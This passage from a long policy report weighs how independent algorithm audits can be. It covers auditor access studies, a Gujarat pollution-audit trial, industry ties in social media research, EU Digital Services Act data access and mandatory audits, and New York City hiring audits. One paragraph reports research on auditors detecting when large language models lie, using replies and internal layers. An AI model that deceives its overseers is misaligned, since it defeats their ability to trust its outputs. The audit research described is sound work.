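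How independent a user-based audit is of the platform depends on how users get the data, although Hacohen calls such audits "entirely independent." A browser extension copies what appeared on the screen, while a user who requests their records under privacy law receives a file the platform prepared. An error in the company's database could affect both that file and the API. Platforms can also obstruct extensions, as Facebook did when it disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the Ad Observatory.

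### Which checks need the company's help

| Check | What the company must do | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| API answers against the public site | Nothing beyond providing the API | That the site doesn't treat the auditor differently |
| API answers against records from browser extensions | Nothing beyond providing the API | That the volunteers resemble other users |
| Cryptographic proof | Commit to a model and compute the proofs | That users get the committed model, and that its inputs are complete |
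| Published code | Release the code and the settings it uses | That the released code is what runs |

An auditor can check much of what appears on a user's screen without the company's help, though the company may try to block the attempt. Scores, settings and rejected posts never appear on screen, so an auditor needs the company's cooperation or a legal order to check them.

A platform could make the other checks more useful by publishing a dated commitment each time it changed its ranking model or settings. This would take little work, since the platform would not have to compute any proofs. If a regulator later demanded the version in use during an election and the platform supplied a different one, it would not match the commitment. Once a version matched, an auditor could run it on posts that volunteers' browsers had saved during the campaign, using the volunteers' account histories,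 and check whether it ranked the posts in the order the volunteers saw.

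## What auditors gain and lose by working with the company

An auditor who works with a company usually sees more than an outsider can, but has to accept some of the material without verifying it and gives the company chances to influence the result. Researchers have tested how much extra access improves an audit. They have also tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor, though that experiment took place in Indian factories.

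### How much access improves an audit

*A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) reviews audits of how platforms remove harmful content and of whether they favour their own products in recommendations. It concludes that outsiders can do meaningful work with little access, but that a platform's support makes it much easier to get precise results and identify causes.

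Researchers who find 500 violent videos on a site can't tell whether the moderators missed 500 out of 600 or 500 out of 50,000, because the removed videos are no longer visible. The company's moderation logs would show how many were removed. The company could also recruit users for a survey, or change the algorithm for a random group of users and compare the results.

All of this depends on the platform's good faith, as Harpenau and colleagues acknowledge, or on adequate penalties for dishonesty. They reviewed methods and did not measure how much the platform's help improves an audit's accuracy. Two other studies have measured the value of access, but for simpler tasks.

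Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models. One predicted which parolees in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. The researchers used records of 25,835 and 221,702 people, and set aside 30% of each dataset for an imaginary auditor looking for racial disparities. They then made the auditor's data worse in various ways and checked whether the auditor still got the right answer. The auditor had one of three kinds of access:

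- Totals only: the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each racial group, with noise added for differential privacy.
- Individual records with the model's predictions.
- Individual records without the predictions, so the auditor had to build a copy of the model.

With all the audit records and an ε of 0.5, every estimate from the noisy totals fell within the range that the original data gave. With only 1,000 people, a wrong conclusion was still unlikely at the same ε. This supports Imana and colleagues' argument that a platform can protect its users' privacy without ruining an audit. But an auditor who finds a disparity in the totals can't use them to look for its cause.

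Individual records allow that, but they can mislead an auditor in more ways. In one test, the model disadvantaged Black parolees by 7 percentage points, but 25% of samples of 500 people and more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed the opposite. These rates seem too high for sampling error alone, which by a rough calculation would reverse the result in about 5% of the smaller samples and 1% of the larger ones. The other reversals probably come from the study's design, which involved retraining the model and resampling the records many times.

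Gaps in the data also caused errors. If the records lacked one field the model relied on heavily, the auditor could badly underestimate a large disparity. An auditor who doesn't know which fields the model uses would have no way to notice. Deleting 1% of the disadvantaged group's values in the five most important fields pushed 28% of estimates outside the expected range, though the auditor could still reach the right overall conclusion.

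Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones, did worst. In an extreme test, the researchers altered the data so that 95% of the people who received a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. With records from one generator, PrivBayes, the model still appeared to treat both groups equally. Three other generators reproduced only part of the disparity. A company that chose synthetic data for honest privacy reasons could therefore still make a biased model look fair. Zaccour and colleagues did not test the artificial dataset proposed in *P2NIA*, but their results are a reason to test it before relying on it.

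Auditors who had to copy the model could also get reliable results, provided they knew its type and settings. For the parole model, they needed about 160% more data.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) asked whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internal workings each network could access, how many queries it could make and how large the network was.

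The researchers trained 1,650 small models, with predictions between 0 and 1, to test how well an auditor could estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the auditor's average error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor's network was large enough. A larger network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends entirely on the model's outputs.

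Access mattered most when the task was to catch a dishonest developer. On half of the queries, the developer secretly swapped the input for a plausible one that reversed the model's answer. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the auditor would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 with any amount of data or computing power. Adding access to the model's raw scores raised this by 0.08 on average, its last internal layer by another 0.06 and its first internal layer by another 0.05. With all three, the auditor scored about 0.69 and would still confuse many honest and manipulated answers.

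The auditor in this experiment had no second source of evidence. On a real platform, auditors can sometimes catch false answers without seeing inside the model by comparing an API with the public site, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proposed. The internal layers in the experiment were genuine but came from the wrong input. A more determined developer might fabricate the layers too, although Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers are harder to fake than one answer.

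They also tested whether an auditor could tell when large language models were lying. With the text of 3,000 replies, the auditor scored 0.90 on average. With 100 replies and access to one of the model's internal layers, it scored 0.92, so a little access made up for having much less data. But the average fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, even with the most data and full access.

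An auditor should therefore decide what to ask for based on the purpose of the audit. A team checking whether a model gives men and women equal scores should probably press for more queries before code. A team that suspects the company of faking answers needs internal data or an outside source to check the answers against. The exact figures won't apply to a social media feed, because the models in the first two tests were tiny and took only five inputs.

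### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), which was less than it usually cost to take and analyse the required samples, and some had evidently stopped taking the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. The title calls the auditors "third-party", but by the classification used for algorithm audits they were second-party, because the factories hired them. The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers made four changes:

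- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings. These "back-checks" were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

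Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates (fine solid particles in smoke), but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit. These figures show the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
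|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories they could not choose, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

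Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

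Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but there is some evidence that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks helped. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply when the bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after engineers had back-checked some of their work there. But Duflo and colleagues did not randomise these changes separately, and they expected some of them to fail alone. For example, a factory could easily bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings.

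Auditors in both groups needed access to the factory, but the groups differed in who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. The trial is therefore good evidence against letting companies hire their own auditors, but it did not test the effect of accepting a company's help with access.

It is less certain how far the result applies to algorithms. The Gujarat auditors mostly competed on price in a market that regulators, factories and auditors all considered unreliable. A university team with a reputation to protect probably has less reason to falsify a report, so the same reform might improve its work less. Back-checking an algorithm is also harder if the company has changed it since the audit and kept no copy of the old version. And the Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, which gave factories a strong reason to care what an honest auditor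 found.

### Industry money in drug trials and social media research

Medicine has much more evidence about company funding. In a 2003 review of studies of drug research for the *BMJ*, Joel Lexchin and colleagues found that company-funded studies favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did, though they were not of lower quality. The reviewers suggested that companies had compared their drugs with poorly chosen alternatives and that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached more favourable results.

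If the company picks the comparison for an algorithm audit, the result could make its ranking system look better than it is, even if the auditor tests it flawlessly. For example, a feed may look calm compared with a chronological feed full of spam, but alarming compared with one designed to reduce hostility.

The most thorough study of industry ties in social media research is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), which covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public databases and lists of company grants for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand. An article counted as tied to industry if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, at least one author had received funding from one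 of these companies, worked for it or collaborated with its employees.

By this measure, 49% of the articles had ties to industry, but a reader could learn of a tie from only 20% of them. Among articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The top 10% of authors received 79% of the industry support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, and almost every author with six or more of these articles had a tie.

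A third of the academic editors who judged the articles also had ties, as did about 30% of the reviewers whose names were public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about four-fifths of the articles had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. This is their least certain figure, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 named ones.

Researchers with industry ties were overrepresented in work on why people share misinformation and underrepresented in work on how platforms and networks shape what spreads. This could be because companies prefer to fund research on users' mistakes rather than on the companies' own products, because they support people who already study misinformation, or because studies of individual behaviour are easier to run with a company's data.

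Unlike the drug reviews, the study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether industry-tied articles reached friendlier conclusions. Its definition of a tie is also broad. A Microsoft grant counts even if the article is about Facebook, and a single paper written with a Google employee counts as much as years of funding. But the researchers probably missed many ties. When they compared editors' CVs with public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They disclosed their own links to industry, including Microsoft's support for a research centre where two of them work, but did not release their data, to protect the people named in it.

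Company control also makes results harder to check. *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science* (Matias, Waldrip and Lazer, 2026) describes a long-standing worry that relying on private companies could produce research that nobody can critique or repeat. Disclosing a grant wouldn't solve this problem, because other researchers would still lack the data.

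### Three positions on cooperation and independence

Critics of company-assisted audits often argue that auditors who cooperate with a company should not call their work independent. Young and colleagues came close to this view when they objected to the pymetrics audit. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) raises the more general concern that the industry facing regulation controls the data regulators would use to make their decisions.

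Critics' best argument is that a company's choice of which teams get its data can skew the published research even if no one is dishonest. Suppose ten teams want to know whether a feed makes people hostile. Five prefer short experiments, which usually find nothing, and five prefer to follow people for years, which more often reveals an effect. If the company gives its data only to the first five, the published research will suggest that the feed is harmless, even though every team chose its own method, reported its results truthfully and kept full control of its paper.

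This is a strong reason to distrust a body of research that depends on one company's choices, but a weaker reason to dismiss a particular audit. Taken literally, the argument would also mean that the new system made the Gujarat auditors no more independent, since they still needed the factories to let them in. It seems more sensible to judge independence by who can choose, pay or dismiss the auditor than by whether the auditor and the company cooperate.

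Others accept cooperation if it comes with safeguards. Wilson and colleagues defended the pymetrics audit on these grounds. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) defend the 2020 election study, which they both worked on. They agree that companies have too much power over data, but reject the charge that the academics let Meta control how they coded their variables. Outside evaluators of AI companies are also trying to agree on safeguards in advance. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for working inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

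The best argument for this position is that if auditors refused to cooperate, only the company would have some of the most important evidence, such as Meta's records of the news people could have seen but didn't. The Gujarat trial also shows that safeguards can greatly reduce false reports, but its safeguards were stronger than those in most hybrid audits. The factories could not pick their auditors, whereas pymetrics agreed to its own audit. Meta could also turn down study designs, which is why Wagner called the academics' position "independence by permission".

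A third view is that company-assisted audits are useful only alongside adversarial ones, which outsiders carry out without the company's permission. Boutopoulou's argument for keeping several routes to data open lends some support to this view, as does Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' proof that auditors can't fully check an API that gives them something they couldn't otherwise learn. The best evidence is how researchers found past errors. AI Forensics used viewing histories donated by volunteers to discover that TikTok's API was omitting public videos. Giglietto found a serious fault in Facebook's research data by comparing them with separate figures that Facebook had published. Researchers who relied on the official research data alone would have had little chance of noticing either error.

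Auditors can't check some of the company's evidence, such as a post's ranking score, against outside data. If they ignored all such evidence, they would lose much of the benefit of cooperating. They could still use outside data to test part of what the company supplied, and give more weight to the rest if that part held up.

### Four ways a company can influence an audit

A company can influence an audit before it starts by deciding which questions it will allow. One safeguard is to have outsiders choose them, as in Meta's Instagram pilot, where an outside editorial board selects the projects, although Meta still decides which data it can provide. Companies could also publish a list of the proposals they refused, with reasons. Pre-registration doesn't help here, because it commits auditors to a question only after the company has agreed to it.

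There is little evidence that letting outsiders choose research projects leads to harder questions. The Gujarat trial didn't test this, because the state had fixed what every auditor had to measure. The skewed topics in social media research suggest a problem but don't show that a particular remedy would work. A platform or funder could test outside selection by letting an outside board choose half of its projects and comparing them with the other half.

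Companies can also favour auditors who are likely to be lenient. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund addresses this problem. These two measures have the best evidence of any of these safeguards, but only when combined with back-checks and pay for accuracy. A similar fund for algorithm audits could collect fees from all large platforms and assign the auditors.

Finding enough auditors without ties to platforms might be difficult. In social media research, nearly all of the most published researchers have worked with a platform or received money from one. A fund would have to either train new auditors or accept experienced ones with some past ties. Assigning auditors to companies they have never worked for might be a reasonable compromise.

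Fear of losing access is harder to detect. An academic who needs a platform's data for the next five years may describe a harmful effect as "mixed evidence", and readers can't easily tell this from honest caution. Working without the company's help doesn't remove the pressure. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch's investigation of Instagram, which ended because of pressure from the company.

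Possible safeguards include full payment in advance, as in the pymetrics audit, and access for a fixed period that the company can't cut short because it dislikes the findings. Platforms could also promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. No one seems to have tested these measures directly. The nearest evidence again comes from Gujarat, where a factory under the new system could not dismiss its auditor for an unfavourable report. Auditors could measure the problem by having a second team, which would have no future dealings with the company, reanalyse a random sample of past audits.

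Finally, a company can influence what the public hears. It may advertise a favourable result, as HireVue did, or try to restrict what the auditor publishes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing the risk to trade secrets. Publicity may also give company-assisted work more influence than it deserves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry-tied articles received about twice as much attention as independent ones, but could not tell whether company publicity, better data or better-known authors explained the difference.

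A contractual right to publish, with a short review for confidential information, is the most direct safeguard. It has worked at least once: Bommasani and colleagues published findings of racial disparities in pymetrics's recommendations under such an agreement. But this right helps only after the company has agreed to an audit.

Funding disclosures often leave out ties to industry. Among the social media articles studied, fewer than half of those with such ties disclosed any. Journals could check authors' histories against public records, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues did, instead of relying on self-reports. A public register that listed each audit before it began would also let readers see which results were never published. Medical journals already expect researchers to register drug trials in advance for this reason.

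## Access and audits required by law

Pymetrics could have refused to share its code, and Meta could reject any experiment the academics proposed. Before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, independent researchers either depended on a platform's cooperation or did work of uncertain legality for which the platform might retaliate, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*. The Act gives some researchers the right to request a platform's internal data, and it separately requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. In the United States, a legal settlement led Meta to change how it delivers housing advertisements, and New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software.

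The Act's strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, though a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes. Amazon and the clothing retailer Zalando challenged their designation, lost and have appealed. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that the three services have until the end of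 December to comply with the extra duties.

### How a researcher requests internal data

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to request data. For public data, such as posts anyone can read, they apply directly to the platform, which usually means using its research API or library. For data that only the company can see, they apply to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator.

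The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision on an application. For much of the industry that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services on the list at the time of its *Researcher survey report* (2025). Researchers elsewhere in the EU can ask their own country's coordinator to assess the application first, and the Irish regulator encourages this because it expects many applications.

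Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is funding the project. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, they must also show that they can protect the data, need it to study a systemic risk in the EU or a platform's response to one, and will publish the results free of charge. A newspaper reporter would not qualify. Hartmann and colleagues want the EU to open this route to journalists and campaign groups, partly because companies may have too much power over the auditors they pay.

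Suppose the university team wants to know whether the Orange Party's posts reached Blue voters. In its application, the team must describe the records it needs and explain why less sensitive ones won't do. EU privacy law gives political opinions special protection, so the team must also give a legal basis for using them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, gives the coordinator 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets a deadline and the conditions of access, and publishes a summary of that request. Irish law requires the platform to provide the data once the regulator has issued such a request, according to the Law Reform Commission's updated *Broadcasting Act 2009*.

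The platform then has 15 days to ask for an amendment, arguing either that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would create a serious weakness in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide. Commercial interests can justify tighter security, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse.

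A platform that still objects can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator can decline to take part, and if the talks fail, the coordinator's decision stands. If every stage took the full time allowed, the team would wait about 33 weeks from its application to the end of mediation. A lawsuit could lengthen the wait. The law firm Matheson notes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform may also be able to challenge a request through an appeal under Irish law.

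Vetted researchers should get better working conditions than users of the existing research tools. Meta wipes its clean room every month, and TikTok makes researchers refresh their data. Under the delegated act, a platform can impose such rules on vetted researchers only if the coordinator has written them into the request. Platforms must also supply the documents needed to understand the data, including change logs, which would have helped the academics in the 2020 election study.

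The coordinator can still require the team to work in a locked environment, possibly one the platform runs. It may also consider a non-disclosure agreement when it sets the conditions. A badly drafted agreement could restrict what the team publishes, even though the team has promised to make its results public.

### Existing experiments, but no new ones

The delegated act's preamble lists examples of data that researchers can request from a platform. These include the results of A/B tests it has already run, in which it tried out a feature on a random group of users. Other examples are records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, and archives of posts that moderators acted on. Research APIs supply little or none of this data.

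If the social network had kept a tenth of its users on a chronological feed, as Twitter did with a smaller group, the Orange and Blue team could ask for the results. But the delegated act contains no procedure for making a platform run an experiment, and it lets a platform refuse a request for data that don't exist. A vetted researcher could not have made Meta carry out the 2020 election study, or test the new feed features that some of the academics wanted.

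The score queries that Imana and colleagues proposed are harder to classify as data. If a platform had stored the relevance scores it gave last month's job advertisements, a researcher could reasonably call them data, but scoring a new advertisement for 4,000 volunteers would mean running the model again. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, consider it unclear how far researchers' access extends to a platform's infrastructure.

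Researchers also have to know what to ask for, which was one of Wagner's main concerns about the Meta study. Platforms must now publish catalogues of their data, and researchers can request items that a catalogue omits. But the catalogues remain "highly superficial", according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

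The meaning of "data" is disputed. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines it, and argues that platforms take advantage of this by reading the word to mean anonymous totals in ready-made datasets. That reading is hard to reconcile with the preamble, which mentions individual users' histories. But a preamble guides how courts interpret a law and doesn't create duties, so a platform could still defend its reading.

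### Slow approvals and the first fine

The delegated act took effect on 29 October 2025. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator published its guidance for applicants in February 2026. By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms.

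In her talk on 16 September, Weller said that coordinators had not approved any applications for non-public data. The 80-working-day deadline for even the latest of those 49 applications had passed about a week earlier. The coordinators may have rejected some applications or extended the deadline for others, and Weller described several rounds of questions before they would consider approval. So far, the delays have come from the regulators and the demands of the process, and no platform is known to have defied a reasoned request.

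The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. When it fined X €120 million in December 2025, it found that X had banned eligible researchers from scraping public posts and had needlessly obstructed those who applied for access. About €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers, and the rest was for X's paid verification badges and its advertising archive.

X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has announced that it will join the case on his side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The Commission approved a compliance plan from X in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Judging by the timing, this is probably the plan the Commission had ordered X to write on researcher access and the advertising archive.

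Meta and TikTok have received only preliminary findings. In October 2025 the Commission said both companies' procedures for requesting public data were too burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. A preliminary finding gives a company the chance to reply and doesn't establish that it broke the law. In May 2026, when the Commission listed its actions on public data for research, X was the only company it had fined. The shopping site AliExpress had settled by making commitments.

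In December 2026 the Commission also accepted commitments from Meta, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). But these cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The issue of researchers' access appears to remain unresolved.

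Researchers have also gone to court themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court issued an emergency order telling X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data on the German election. One national court's emergency order settles little, and Peers notes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can enforce the Act this way. If they can't, researchers who are refused access by a platform have to wait for a regulator to act.

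### Yearly audits that the platform pays for

Article 37 requires each of the largest platforms to commission and pay for an audit of its compliance with the Act at least once a year. Panigutti and colleagues explain that the platform must give the auditor meaningful access to its algorithms and computer systems, including test environments. The auditor could therefore test changes to a ranking system, which a vetted researcher has no clear right to do.

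The Act calls these audits independent and sets rules to protect that independence. The audit firm can't sell the platform other services connected with the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It can audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

But the platform still chooses the audit firm and can choose a different one the next year. For this reason, AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, written with AI Forensics while the Commission was drafting the audit rules, classes the work as second-party. The two groups warn of "audit capture", in which auditors try to please clients to keep lucrative contracts. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, and the auditors' readings became much more accurate after reforms that included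 ending this arrangement.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked three of the Act's rules on algorithms for the first round of reports, published in late 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
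| No advertising to children based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Relied on the age users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
| No advertising targeted by sensitive traits, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such traits | Noted that advertisers were responsible by contract for the data they used | Tested that the system blocked banned keywords |

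Some of these checks would miss the problem the rule was meant to prevent. A 12-year-old who claims to be 19 would count as an adult in the Facebook and Instagram audits. An advertiser on YouTube can't select people with diabetes, but might reach many of them by selecting people interested in sugar-free recipes. Checking the menu of options would not reveal this.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that the Facebook and Instagram reports had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although people use the two services differently. The auditors followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, whereas a recommendation system can change every day.

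KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it could not verify something, while YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on evidence that was not obviously stronger. This difference might encourage platforms to look for lenient auditors. But KPMG was working for TikTok when it reported those failures, which counts against the strongest version of the argument that platforms capture the auditors they hire.

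Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. To check the rule on children, for example, an auditor could create accounts for imaginary 15-year-olds, have some watch football videos and others make-up tutorials, and see whether their advertisements differed. This is good advice, though the researchers specialise in such tests. They could read only the public versions of the reports, so the auditors may have done more than the paper describes. Later rounds of audits may also be better.

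Terzis and colleagues had warned in 2024, before any of these reports appeared, that traditional audit firms might reduce ambitious research methods to standard procedures, or lose them to subcontracting and tight deadlines. The first reports fit the warning about standard procedures fairly well. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics want non-profit auditors to have funding that doesn't depend on platforms hiring them. They also want vetted researchers to have access to the unredacted audit reports. Both groups do adversarial audits themselves and would benefit from such funding, but access to the full reports would let other researchers check criticisms like those of Solarova and colleagues.

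### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2022 the US Department of Justice accused Meta of breaking the law against housing discrimination, partly through the algorithm that decided who saw an advertisement. Meta settled and built the Variance Reduction System. While a housing advertisement runs, this system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of the wider audience that could have seen it. It then adjusts the advertisement's bids in the auction to bring the makeup of the two groups closer together. The settlement set numerical targets, and an outside consultancy, Guidehouse, checked whether Meta met them.

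In 2025 Imana and colleagues published their own evaluation of the system, which they tested without Meta's help by buying advertisements as any customer could. They found that the system reduced the disparities but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

They also criticised the targets for counting views rather than people. If 500 white users each saw an advertisement for a flat once and 100 Black users each saw it five times, each group would account for 500 views, but far fewer Black users would have learned about the flat.

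The settlement also allowed Meta to close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people. If a housing ad reached 600 white and 400 Black users, cutting the number of white users to 400 would remove the disparity without showing the ad to any more Black users. Guidehouse could still have accurately confirmed that Meta had met every target. Outsiders were the ones who questioned whether the settlement measured the right thing.

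Imana and colleagues proposed a simpler method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The Justice Department had forced Meta to change a live algorithm, which no auditor in the earlier cases could do, but the results still depended heavily on the details of the change.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have been allowed to use certain automated hiring tools only if the tool has had an independent audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The audit must report how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race, and each combination of the two. The pymetrics audit left out the combinations. The audit must also report the impact ratios used in the four-fifths rule, but employers don't have to meet any particular ratio.

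Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public list and employers put the summaries in different parts of their websites. Some employers later replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

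Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit, although more than 98% reportedly use software to handle job applications. The law does not cover all of this software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers theirs, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The researchers knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law.

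In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparing races or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparing only men and women.

The true results could be worse, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects half of the white applicants and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 1. Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 50 out of 200, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.5.

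Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for each group and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which they acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The choice of data caused other problems. Employers can rely on an audit that pools records from several companies, so the report on an employer's website may include little or no data on its own applicants. This may be why several employers that used HireVue's tools published some identical results. If there are too few real records, an auditor can use test data. At least one audit gave imaginary applicants random scores, which will usually make a tool look fair.

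For tools that give applicants a score, the law requires a calculation of the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could show little disparity on this measure but a much larger one at the cutoff it uses.

One auditor judged whether tools had "passed", even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The researchers recommend that employers send audits to a public agency that posts them all in one place and keeps the old ones. This would make audits easier to find, but employers could still choose the auditor, and a pooled average would still be uninformative about a particular job.

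### Which decisions the law has taken from companies

| | Vetted researchers (EU, Article 40) | Yearly audits (EU, Article 37) | Hiring audits (New York City) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the question | Researchers, with the coordinator's approval | EU law | City rules |
| Holds the data | Platform, unless the coordinator has it send a copy | Platform | Employer or software vendor |
| Runs the analysis | Researchers | Auditor | Auditor |
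| Pays | Researchers or their funders | Platform | Employer or vendor |
| Controls publication | Researchers, within any confidentiality terms | Platform must publish, but can redact | Employer must publish a summary |

The law has reduced companies' control most over which questions are studied. A platform can no longer avoid an audit of its advertising to children by declining to discuss the subject, and a coordinator can approve a research project that the platform dislikes. Companies also have less control over publication, though they can still black out parts of a report or put it somewhere hard to find on a website.

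Both audit laws still let the audited company, or the vendor of its software, choose and pay the auditor. Companies do not choose or pay vetted researchers, but by mid-September 2026 no one had received approval or data through the vetting process.

Companies also still hold the original records. A reasoned request can make a platform hand over a log of who saw which posts, but researchers will need to check it against other sources, as Giglietto did with Facebook's link data. If the answer depends on an experiment the platform has never run, Article 40 gives researchers no way to order one.

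## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

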